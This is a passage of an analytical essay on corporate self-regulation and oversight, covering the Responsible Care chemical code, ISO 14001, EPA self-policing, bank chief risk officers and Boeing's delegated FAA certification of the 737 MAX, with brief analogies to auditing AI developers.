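Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which consisted of ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The practices covered inputs, such as procedures and specialized staff, but did not specify results. For example, members had to work on the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each company decided how much to reduce and how. King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

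Once a year, each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify it. A member of the association's board described this approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could impose on one another. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

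Some scholars thought an industry's environmental code could work. Executives who have to discuss their record in front of their peers may be embarrassed into improving it, managers may come to share the code's values, and companies can learn from each other how to reduce waste. Others expected two problems known from insurance: adverse selection, in which poor performers join because membership hides their record, and moral hazard, in which members slacken once membership protects them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, since the whole industry suffers when one company fails to control itself.

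### How King and Lenox measured improvement

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The association included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

The plants reported their emissions in pounds, but a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by the amount that triggers emergency rules after an accidental spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. A plant's total emissions in a year are

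$$E_{it} = \sum_c w_c\, e_{cit}$$

where $e_{cit}$ is the number of pounds of chemical $c$ that plant $i$ released in year $t$, and $w_c$ is one divided by the threshold.

Large plants naturally emit more than small ones, and makers of synthetic fibres emit more than makers of industrial gases. For each narrow sector and year, King and Lenox estimated the emissions to expect from a plant with a given number of employees:

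$$E^*_{it} = \alpha_{jt} + \beta_{1jt}\,s_{it} + \beta_{2jt}\,s_{it}^2$$

Here $s_{it}$ is the plant's size and $j$ its sector. The gap between actual and expected emissions, put on a standard scale, shows whether the plant is dirtier or cleaner than similar plants. King and Lenox called this relative emissions and averaged it over a company's plants to get a company score. They measured improvement both as the yearly fall in relative emissions and as the yearly percentage fall in total emissions.

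The toxicity weights are open to dispute. King and Lenox tried two other scales, which correlated with theirs at only 0.43 and 0.13, even though all three are supposed to measure the same thing. They report that using the second scale did not change their findings.

### Members did not improve faster

Companies in the programme in 1990 were bigger, better known and more specialized in chemicals than the rest. They also worked in dirtier sectors, and their plants had higher emissions than similar plants in the same sector. Most of these companies can hardly have joined to hide behind the code, despite the appearance of adverse selection, because they already belonged to the association when it introduced the code. Later entrants were also dirtier than the companies that stayed out, but King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join or that clean ones left.

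Members' relative emissions improved more slowly than those of comparable non-members from 1990 to 1996. The difference was 0.045 points a year at company level, on a scale where a typical year-to-year change is about 0.4. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the estimate still indicated slower improvement under membership but was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during those years. King and Lenox called the evidence for slower improvement weak and relied mainly on finding no sign that members did better.

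They also used total emissions to compare the years before and after the code began. The table shows by how many percentage points the yearly rate of improvement rose after 1989. The figures for members are the sum of two published coefficients, one for the period and one for members in that period.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, compared with one another | 10.8 | 1.7 |
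| Companies, each compared with itself | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants, compared with one another | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants, each compared with itself | 19.3 | 10.7 |

The difference between members and non-members is statistically significant in all four rows. King and Lenox concluded that members were improving no faster than before the code. This fits the company figures better than the plant figures, because members' plants apparently did improve faster after 1989, although their pace increased less than that of other plants.

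The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years, so a member could truthfully tell the public that emissions had fallen, and credit the code for it. Only the comparison with companies outside the programme showed that the decline was not evidence that the code worked.

Comparing members with non-members would underestimate Responsible Care's effect on the industry if the programme also led non-members to improve. It may have done so, because two of its codes told members to audit their suppliers and customers and to train them where necessary. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. On the other hand, Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the whole industry might have improved without the programme.

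Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990 than they were and left them less to improve. The models explain little of the variation in improvement, partly because emissions tend to fall in jumps when a plant installs new equipment. Given these weaknesses, the code could have had a modest benefit, but the figures would be hard to explain if it had strongly changed its members' plants.

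### What certification added

The association was already moving towards outside verification when King and Lenox published their results. By 2002 the industry could reply that the study described an old programme. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry had replaced the codes with a "modernized management system" and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The association also came to require outside auditors to certify each member's management system.

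Certification makes it harder for a company to claim procedures it does not have. It does less to stop companies from choosing easy targets, which was the code's other weakness. An auditor who confirms that a company has a plan to reduce waste, has put someone in charge of it and reviews it every year would also have to approve the plan to save office paper, provided the paperwork is in order. In Bromley and Powell's terms, certification targets the gap between policy and practice but may leave the gap between means and ends as wide as before.

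King later took a more favourable view of Responsible Care. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he wrote that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, that they discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that they have forums where members can negotiate new rules. He cited a federal report crediting his research with Lenox for directly helping the programme "achieve its promise".

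That credit is for how the programme was redesigned. Another comparison of members' and non-members' emissions would be needed to show how the redesign affected pollution. Lower emissions after certification would not be enough, because Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had been getting cleaner anyway, mainly through public pressure and more efficient production.

### ISO 14001 and what its auditors inspect

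The International Organization for Standardization issued ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems, in 1996. To be certified, a plant must write an environmental policy, list the laws that apply to it and the ways its work affects the environment, and set targets. It must also assign responsibilities, train staff, keep records, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays, reads the documents and talks to employees to check whether the system exists and whether people follow it.

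ISO 14001 sets no limits on emissions. It requires a commitment to obey the law and keep improving, but a plant that starts out dirty and improves slowly can hold the same certificate as the cleanest plant in its sector. Trellis' *ISO 14001 certification still relevant* compares the standard with ISO 9001, the older quality management standard it was modeled on. Just as a company can follow all its quality procedures and still make bad products, it can have an ISO 14001 system without being committed to improving its environmental performance.

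Getting certified still demands more of a plant than signing a code, because setting up the system can take a lot of work and an auditor can refuse the certificate. But it is hard for the plant's customers to know whether anyone uses the system between audits.

The management scholar Olivier Boiral interviewed people at certified plants in Canada and published the results in 2007. He found that part of the activity around the standard was ceremonial, in Meyer and Rowan's sense. People hurried to update documents before the auditor's visit, and the system had less to do with their daily work than the documents suggested. Interviews cannot show how common this behaviour is, but they help explain how a plant can pass an honest audit with a system it neglects for most of the year, since the auditor sees the system in the weeks when it is at its best.

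Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared the environmental performance of certified plants by how well they had implemented the standard. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), they found that better implementation was associated with better performance, and that certified firms that had put little time and money into maintaining and updating their systems did not differ significantly from uncertified firms in environmental performance.

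The test found no significant difference, but it could have missed a small benefit. The comparison also does not prove that careful implementation reduces pollution. Plants that keep their environmental system up to date probably also maintain their valves and train their operators, and might have been cleaner without any standard. Either way, customers cannot rely on the certificate to distinguish careful plants from careless ones, as the auditor's visit was supposed to do, because both hold the same certificate.

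The finding also helps to explain why research on ISO 14001 has produced inconsistent results. A study that counts every certified plant as an adopter averages plants that use the system with plants that have it only on paper, so its result depends on the mix in the sample. Ferron Vilchez therefore treats the decision as a choice among not adopting the standard, adopting it in earnest, and adopting it symbolically.

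### Plants that promised to police themselves

Since the mid-1990s, a plant has been able to avoid much or all of the punitive part of an EPA fine if it discovers the violation through its own checks, reports it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent it from recurring. The policy reduces what the agency spends on finding violations and what the plant pays in fines, but it helps the environment only if the plant continues to check for and correct violations after receiving the reduction.

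Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when industrial plants follow through on commitments to self-regulate. Their sample was American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They treated the commitment as a symbolic act that may or may not have consequences, and looked at whether plants' compliance practices and results improved afterwards.

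One study found that plants were more likely to keep their commitments to self-regulate when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

The first two findings seem to conflict, since frequent inspections are a kind of threat, but the two forms of pressure differ in when they come and what they apply to. Surveillance applies to all of a plant's conduct, before and after it promises to regulate itself. An explicit threat comes at the moment of the promise and is meant to get the plant to make it. For instance, a regulator may announce that it is about to inspect a group of plants and invite them to report their violations first. A manager can remove that threat by reporting something, whatever the plant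 does in the following years.

### Why threatened promises were weaker

Short and Toffel explain the pattern by managers' motives. Some managers want to obey the law because they think they should, and a voluntary commitment gives them something to live up to. If the regulator uses a threat to get the commitment, managers may feel that they owe nothing beyond making it. Surveillance need not have this effect, because it leaves the decision to commit with the plant. If the regulator also watches competitors, managers may be reassured that others are not saving money by cheating.

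Selection could produce the same result. Without a threat, a plant has little reason to come forward unless it already intends to run things properly. A threat also brings in plants that would rather have said nothing. Their weaker record afterwards would then reflect the kind of plant that responds to threats, rather than any effect of the threat on motives. The finding about poor compliers fits this explanation because it shows that a plant's character before the promise matters. But controlling for past violations would not rule out selection, because they are an imperfect guide to a manager's intentions.

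Another, simpler reading is that managers respond to the chance of getting caught. A plant that expects inspectors every year keeps its promise because breaking it is risky, while a plant that made its promise to avoid a particular inspection relaxes once the risk of that inspection has passed. On this reading, surveillance works as deterrence and appeals to conscience add little.

The best policy depends on which explanation is right. If threats damage motivation, a regulator who forces every company to make commitments may get less from those that would have acted on their own. If the pattern is due to selection, compulsion does not damage motivation, but the regulator should expect little from the companies it had to compel and focus its inspections on them. If deterrence explains the pattern, the regulator can demand commitments freely as long as inspections continue afterwards. Regulators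 chose which plants to inspect or threaten for their own reasons, so the data cannot firmly distinguish between the three explanations.

All three readings support continued inspection, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. Self-regulation seems to work best with the companies that need it least. Short and Toffel see the result for poor compliers as a substantial limit on using self-regulation to reform struggling organizations. An earlier study of 16 chemical plants by Nash and Howard, cited by King and Lenox, found that Responsible Care had the most influence on companies that already had an environmental programme.

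### Auditing procedures and measuring results

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. An outsider has no stake in the industry's reputation, and an informed one can find out how a particular company performs. The early Responsible Care programme lacked both independence and information, because each company wrote its own report for an association of its competitors. ISO 14001 auditors are outsiders, but the plant pays them, and they are well informed about its procedures but not its pollution. EPA inspectors are independent of the plant and can look for breaches of the law, which may partly explain why plants kept their promises better under close surveillance.

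None of the three arrangements made its approval depend on how much a plant polluted compared with similar plants. King and Lenox, and Aravind and Christmann, made this comparison from outside and exposed the weak points of the code and the certificate. King and Lenox add that they studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate public reporting rules, and that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. In industries with less data, a certificate may be worth as little as it was at the badly run plants without anyone knowing.

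Measuring results can't entirely replace inspecting procedures. A plant's yearly emissions are a poor guide to its risk of an accident like Bhopal, because serious accidents are so rare that a dangerous plant can go decades without one. Judging that risk requires looking at how the plant handles its chemicals and trains its staff.

The nuclear industry's experience suggests that such inspections can work. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, whose research King and Lenox summarize, considered the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies and little price competition, and the institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when an operator ignored it. It did so twice, and in one case the commission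 ordered a shutdown.

Rees's judgement that the institute reduced the risk of accidents is hard to test, for the same reason that accident figures are a poor guide to any single plant. Where results can be counted, though, it takes little effort to compare certified plants with the rest every few years and check whether the certified ones still do better. An audit of how AI developers use their compute would check an input, as the Responsible Care codes did, but there would be no equivalent of an emissions register to compare its findings with.

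## Chief risk officers at American banks

Chief risk officers may have made American banks riskier, even though they were qualified and had real influence. Many large banks appointed one in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Sociologists found that banks with a chief risk officer held more of the riskiest derivatives, a kind of financial contract that helped spread the losses in 2008. But two finance scholars found that banks with stronger risk management came through the crisis better.

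### Why banks appointed them

A chief risk officer is the executive responsible for managing risk across a whole bank. The manager of each department sees only part of that risk. One department may lend to home buyers, another may trade securities built from mortgages, and a third may have contracts with firms that would fail if mortgages went bad. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, as saying that senior managers at some firms had not realized how many ways their firms were exposed to subprime mortgages.

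Chief risk officers understood their job in different ways, according to *Risk Management at Crunch Time*. Some wanted an influential voice in important business decisions, while others tried to build risk measures into how their banks judged performance.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco. The act did not require banks to hire a chief risk officer, but many commercial banks responded by appointing one, according to *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), UC Irvine's summary of a talk by Frank Dobbin. His co-author Kim Pernell says in a Newswise release that chief executives promoted risk experts to show that they were complying with the law and taking risk seriously. Rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, also considered how banks managed risk, which gave banks another reason to put someone visibly in charge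 of it.

The 2002 act cannot be the whole explanation. Ellul and Yerramilli counted anyone with bank-wide responsibility for risk as a chief risk officer, and by that definition 40 percent of the banks in their sample already had one in 1994. Their broader measure of risk management rose fastest in 2000. They suggest that banks were reacting to heavy losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 and to a 1999 law that let them enter new lines of business.

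### More of the riskiest derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share, a loan, a currency or an interest rate. Futures and forwards, which are old and fairly simple, fix a price now for a later sale. In a swap, two parties exchange streams of payments. A credit derivative pays out if a borrower defaults. Many derivatives are "over-the-counter", meaning that the parties negotiate them privately instead of trading on an exchange. *From bombs to boons* argues that this market grew so large with so little public supervision because people's understanding of derivatives and risk changed during the 1990s.

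In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Pernell, Jung and Dobbin examined the derivatives that the 157 largest American banks held between 1995 and 2010. They separated over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives from futures and forwards. The first group is riskier because the other party may be unable to pay, or the bank may be unable to exit the contract at the value it expected. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskier group but no more likely to use futures and forwards. Bank of America and Wells Fargo were among the banks whose holdings rose sharply after they appointed a chief risk officer.

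The difference between the two groups of derivatives suggests that banks with risk officers were not simply expanding all their trading, because their futures and forwards should then have grown too. But a bank planning to move into credit derivatives would have had a good reason to hire a risk expert first, which would produce the same pattern even if the officer had no influence on the decision.

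The size of a bank's derivative holdings is also an imperfect measure of its risk. Banks usually report derivatives by the value of the underlying assets, which can be far more than they stand to lose. A contract that protects the bank against a default on one of its own loans adds to the total just as a speculative contract does.

### What the officers wanted

Pernell and colleagues proposed two explanations for the increase. One is the officers' professional outlook. Risk experts had become important in the 1980s, when banks needed help with one crisis after another. They lost influence in the booming 1990s and responded by presenting themselves as people who could raise profits. They said their aim was to maximize risk-adjusted returns, which means earning as much as possible for the amount of risk taken.

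A risk officer who wants to prevent a catastrophe will value a wide margin between the risks a bank takes and the most it could bear, but one who wants the best risk-adjusted return will see an unused margin as a missed opportunity. Pernell describes risk officers who thought this margin did not serve shareholders and who saw derivatives as a way to raise risk to the limit of what was allowed.

The aim also depends heavily on how well the bank can estimate risk. Suppose a bank estimates that two trades could each lose at most $50 million, and expects the first to earn $10 million and the second $15 million. An officer who compares profit with risk will prefer the second. If the estimate leaves out a rare but enormous loss on that trade, the officer has chosen the more dangerous one, and its results will look excellent until the loss happens.

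Dobbin pointed out in his 2015 talk that compliance specialists usually enlarge their role by exaggerating the likelihood of government sanctions. Chief risk officers also advertised their ability to comply with the law, but they had come to believe that they served the bank mainly by increasing its returns.

### What other managers stopped doing

The other explanation is that managers on the trading desks policed their own risky behaviour less once they saw that a senior executive was looking after risk. This could happen even if the chief risk officer did not favour risk. Dobbin and his co-authors suggested this effect and called it "organizational licensing". They likened its effect on a whole bank to "moral licensing", psychologists' term for the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something questionable afterwards.

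Assigning responsibility for a goal to specific people had helped employers promote more women and black workers, but it may also lead other managers to do less toward that goal. Before a company appoints a diversity officer, its managers may be doing little about diversity that they could stop doing. Trading managers presumably already had some habits of caution, so a new chief risk officer could reduce risk only by preventing more bad trades than those managers stopped preventing.

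Derivative holdings alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the bank's total rises whether a risk officer recommends credit derivatives or a trading manager becomes careless with them. The lack of an increase in futures and forwards does not help either, because neither explanation implies that they should increase. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need to know who proposed the trades and whether the trading desks' own checks weakened, or to compare officers with different professional aims.

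Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis, but they had far less trouble with derivatives. This may suggest that appointing an officer does not by itself make traders careless. Pernell asked whether Canadian officers had a different professional agenda, or whether chief executives and large investors kept them in check. Canadian banks may also have differed in other ways that mattered more.

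The two explanations would call for different remedies. A bank could address the officers' outlook by hiring people who see their job as preventing disasters and by not tying their pay to profits. Those changes would do little about licensing. To address that, the bank would have to keep trading managers answerable for the risks on their own desks.

### Banks with stronger risk management lost less

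Ellul and Yerramilli suspected that some banks might appoint risk managers merely to satisfy regulators and leave the real power with the traders, so they measured how much standing the chief risk officer had and how closely the board paid attention to risk. They studied 72 publicly listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78 percent of American banking assets at the end of 2007. They collected six facts about each company for each year from 1994 to 2009, using annual reports and other filings.

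| Component of the index | Average over the sample |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 80.6% of cases |
| The officer is an executive officer | 40.2% of cases |
| The officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% of cases |
| The officer's pay without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in finance | 30.7% of cases |
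| The risk committee met more often than the average committee that year | 43.9% of cases |

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six components into one index with a statistical method that gives the most weight to those that tend to rise and fall together. Companies have to publish only the pay of their five best-paid executives, so the researchers estimated the pay of the many risk officers who ranked lower.

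Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the size of a bank's losses on its worst days:

$$\text{Tail risk}_{j,t} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d \in W_{j,t}} r_{j,d}$$

Here $r_{j,d}$ is the return on bank $j$'s shares on day $d$, $W_{j,t}$ is the worst 5 percent of trading days in year $t$, and $n$ is the number of those days. The average was 0.047, so a typical bank's shares lost 4.7 percent on such a day.

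Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11 percent lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli also examined changes within each bank between 1995 and 2010. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was followed by a 13 percent fall in tail risk, which would reduce the average loss on a bad day from 4.7 to about 4.1 percent.

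Cautious banks may choose both strong risk management and safe investments. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. The banks that did worst in the 1998 crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not improve it any faster than other banks. As with the diversity practices, comparing each bank with itself over time could not rule out the possibility that a bank became more cautious and therefore strengthened risk management and sold risky assets in the same year.

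To deal with that problem, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how much the index had risen between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. That rise predicted a bank's own index in later years, but a change in the bank's own attitude to risk could hardly have caused it. When they used only the part of the index predicted this way, higher scores still went with lower tail risk. The test assumes that banks of similar size had nothing else in common that affected their later risk, which is debatable. Ellul and Yerramilli thought that strong risk management restrains banks and also that cautious banks choose it, and that it is very difficult to tell how much each contributes.

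### Having an officer and having a strong one

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pernell and colleagues examined what happened when a bank had a chief risk officer at all. By 2008, every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had one, at least under their broad definition, so differences in the index by then came from the officer's rank and pay and from the board's committee.

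The studies also measured different outcomes. Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant connection between a bank's index before the crisis and how much it traded derivatives during the crisis. Over the longer period, banks that traded more derivatives had very slightly lower tail risk. A chief risk officer could therefore have encouraged a bank to hold more derivatives even if strong risk management reduced its losses overall.

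Pernell and Ellul and Yerramilli still disagree about the risk officers' power. Pernell says that banks gave their risk experts much more power by making them executives, and Ellul and Yerramilli count executive status as a strength in their index. If the officers wanted to take risk up to the limit, the most powerful ones should have done the most damage.

A further test by Ellul and Yerramilli partly explains this. They replaced the index with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's committee. During the crisis, higher relative pay for the officer was associated mainly with higher profits, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better committee. This is roughly what one would expect if officers pursued returns and informed directors restrained them. The pattern did not hold over the whole period from 1995 to 2010. Higher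 relative pay was associated with lower tail risk when they compared different banks, but neither measure had a clear effect when they compared each bank with itself.

High rank and pay do not guarantee independence. Treasury & Risk's *Bank Risk Officers Earn Big Bucks* (2011) reports that Bank of America awarded its chief risk officer $11.4 million in 2010, more than any other executive at the bank, and that he became its chief financial officer the next year. Such an officer would score very well on the index, but someone who hopes to move into running the business may not want to antagonize the executives in charge of it.

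Whom a chief risk officer reports to may be a better sign of independence. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) cites that result and studies what happened when the law required banks to have both a chief risk officer and a risk committee.

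### Committees and officers required by law

According to Davies in *Reporting for duty*, some large institutions were already changing whom their risk officers reported to before the law required it. In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation. Under the act and the Federal Reserve's rules for applying it, publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a separate risk committee of the board. The committee had to meet at least quarterly, with an independent director as chair. All members had to understand risk management, and at least one had to be an expert in it.

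Companies with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who had experience assessing a bank's risks and reported directly to both the chief executive and the committee. The rules as first proposed also gave the committee specific duties, such as setting risk limits for each line of business and making sure managers kept to them, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. The larger companies had until January 2015 to comply and the others until that July. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion.

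Many banks already had a committee or an officer when the act passed, so Balasubramanyan and colleagues could compare them with banks that the law forced to add one. They used data from 2005 to 2015 and a model of this form:

$$\text{Risk}_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_i + \beta_2 A_t + \beta_3\,(T_i \times A_t) + \text{controls}$$

$T_i$ is 1 for a bank that the law forced to change and 0 for one that already complied, and $A_t$ is 1 for the years afterwards. The coefficient $\beta_3$ measures how much more, or less, risk changed at the banks that had to adopt something new than at the others. The main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

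Risk fell sharply in both groups after 2010. There was no significant difference between the 14 banks that had to create a committee and the 38 that already had one. A comparison of banks on either side of the $10 billion threshold also showed no effect. Results were mixed for one other measure, the estimated chance that a bank would default.

Daily share price movements fell less at the banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer than at those that already had one, the opposite of what would be expected if the requirement reduced risk. The difference equaled 23 percent of the level at a typical bank. This is weak support for Pernell and colleagues because it rests on only four banks, and because the banks that already had an officer had become riskier during the crisis, so their risk had more room to fall afterwards. The difference was no longer significant when Balasubramanyan and colleagues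 left out 2008 and 2009, and they found no significant increase in derivatives trading at any point.

They offered two possible reasons for the lack of an effect. Banks may have appointed committees and officers without giving them power, although close supervision makes this less likely. Or the new oversight may have worked, but led some banks to take less risk while others took more because they now felt confident they could manage it. Banks did mention risk more often in their yearly filings, where the word appeared an average of 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

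The study tested whether banks had the required committee or officer, much as Pernell and colleagues had done for the earlier period. The researchers could check from public filings whether a committee was separate, had an independent chair and met every quarter, but not whether its members understood risk management. For officers, they could record only whether an executive's title included the word "risk". They could not see whether the officer really reported to the chief executive and the committee, so their results do not show whether a legal right of access to the board makes a risk officer more effective.

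## Safety staff who act for the regulator inside Boeing

Investigators have been able to ask safety staff at the aircraft maker Boeing whom they really report to, unlike at the banks. Well over 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator. The rules require them to do this work independently of Boeing, but Boeing pays them.

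### How a company comes to approve its own aircraft

The FAA must certify an American manufacturer's new type of aircraft before anyone can buy or use it in the United States. The FAA has too few people to check every part of a design, and the manufacturer's own engineers know the product best, so the FAA delegates much of the checking to them. Regulators in other countries do the same.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes how this delegation changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, many of them employees of the manufacturer, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorizes a whole company, and the company chooses the members of a unit that acts for the FAA. Boeing received its authorization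 in 2009. An engineer who had worked at Boeing under both systems told the Seattle Times that the earlier representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would have, and that this check no longer existed.

Unlike an outside evaluator placed inside an AI company, a member of Boeing's unit has a career in the company to protect.

### Where company pressure can enter an approval

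Boeing's design engineers first have to show that a system meets the FAA's rules. The FAA decides which parts of their work to check itself and which to leave to the unit. It is supposed to check anything new or critical to safety itself and delegate only well-understood, low-risk designs. How Boeing describes a system can therefore affect who checks it.

For the 737 MAX, Boeing developed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the airplane's nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2013 a unit member approved Boeing's decision to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system instead of a new function. Boeing feared that a new function would require more certification work and pilot training.

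When the FAA delegates an item, a unit member reviews the tests and analysis and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies. The member's supervisor at Boeing influences their pay, promotion and next assignment. Refusing to approve a design can also delay colleagues' work and deliveries to airlines, so the member may feel pressure even without an explicit threat.

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX. Among those who answered, 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In its findings, the House committee says that the 39 percent had experienced undue pressure, a stronger claim than its own description of the survey supports. The two executives who had run the MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure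 a significant problem.

Under the new system, Boeing managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between unit members and the FAA's specialists, partly to limit the number of questions the specialists received. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that unit members could contact the agency directly only with technical questions about a documented way of complying with a rule. A broader concern about a design could reach a Boeing manager without ever reaching the FAA.

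At the end, the FAA reviews the unit's work according to risk and issues the certificate. The office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees for about 1,500 unit members. Of the 45, 24 were engineers, and only six of those were senior. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing's unit. In February 2017, three unions with members at the FAA warned that audits after certification were unlikely to catch an unsafe feature.

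### What investigators found about the 737 MAX

One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. The House committee investigated for 18 months, received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. Its Democratic staff wrote the report.

The committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much. The agency had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. These totals are weak evidence by themselves, because four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The committee also examined only Boeing's unit.

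The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA could not independently judge how Boeing's unit had handled MCAS, a new feature that deserved close scrutiny. According to the committee, if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls, which was a major factor in both crashes.

In several cases, unit members knew about a safety issue and did not tell the FAA. Some had raised it inside Boeing, and no rule required them to pass it on. The committee thought these unit members had interpreted compliance too narrowly. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If that is right, the delegated checks were partly a case of means–ends decoupling, since an airplane model that met the rules had two crashes in less than five months. Undue pressure is a different failure,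 because the rules require the company to protect unit members from interference. Where managers applied pressure, Boeing had the required unit, but the unit lacked the independence it was supposed to have.

Boeing also had influence within the FAA. The committee reported that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In an FAA survey in 2019 and 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service said external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the agency's aviation safety staff responded, and dissatisfied employees may have been more likely to respond.

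Boeing replied that change was hard but that it was "dedicated to doing the work", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The FAA said it welcomed the scrutiny but maintained that its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs".

### A safety management system that few employees understood

In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which reformed certification and ordered an expert panel to review companies that hold this kind of authorization for large airplanes, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by the company and two unions, and conducted over 250 interviews of at least an hour each. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel's February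 2024 report, made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

Much of the report concerns Boeing's safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging risks and checking whether safeguards work. When the FAA asked manufacturers about such systems in 2009, Boeing replied that it expected the benefits for its own safety and compliance "to be small". It later promised to introduce one as part of a settlement with the FAA that took effect in January 2016 and closed 13 enforcement cases and investigations. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. The settlement also barred the delegated unit's two most senior people from advocating for Boeing, because the FAA had found that unit members were representing the company's interests instead of the agency's. In 2020 the FAA accepted that Boeing's safety management system met the relevant standards.

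The panel agreed that the written procedures matched the international and American frameworks. But many employees did not know what the system was for or how it worked. The manuals set out the duties of people in designated safety positions and left most other employees to infer theirs. The manuals were also complicated and kept changing. When Boeing revised the main one between 2022 and 2023, it explained the changes only as "Major Rewrite". The panel believed that Boeing had written the documents mainly to comply with the frameworks.

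Boeing also counted how many employees completed the safety training without measuring what they had learned. It kept its older safety procedures running alongside the new system, and employees in all kinds of jobs doubted that the new system would last. Product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

All this is close to what Meyer and Rowan predicted, but the panel described more confusion than pretence, and people at different sites understood the system differently. This resembles what Crilly and colleagues called "muddling through". The panel also noted in Boeing's favour that the training had become more practical each year and that a programme in which trained employees explain the system to their colleagues was working well.

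The panel did not publish how many interviewees gave each answer, so its report is better evidence of what kinds of problems existed than of how common they were. Some interviewees said Boeing's legal department had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

### New reporting lines and old supervisors

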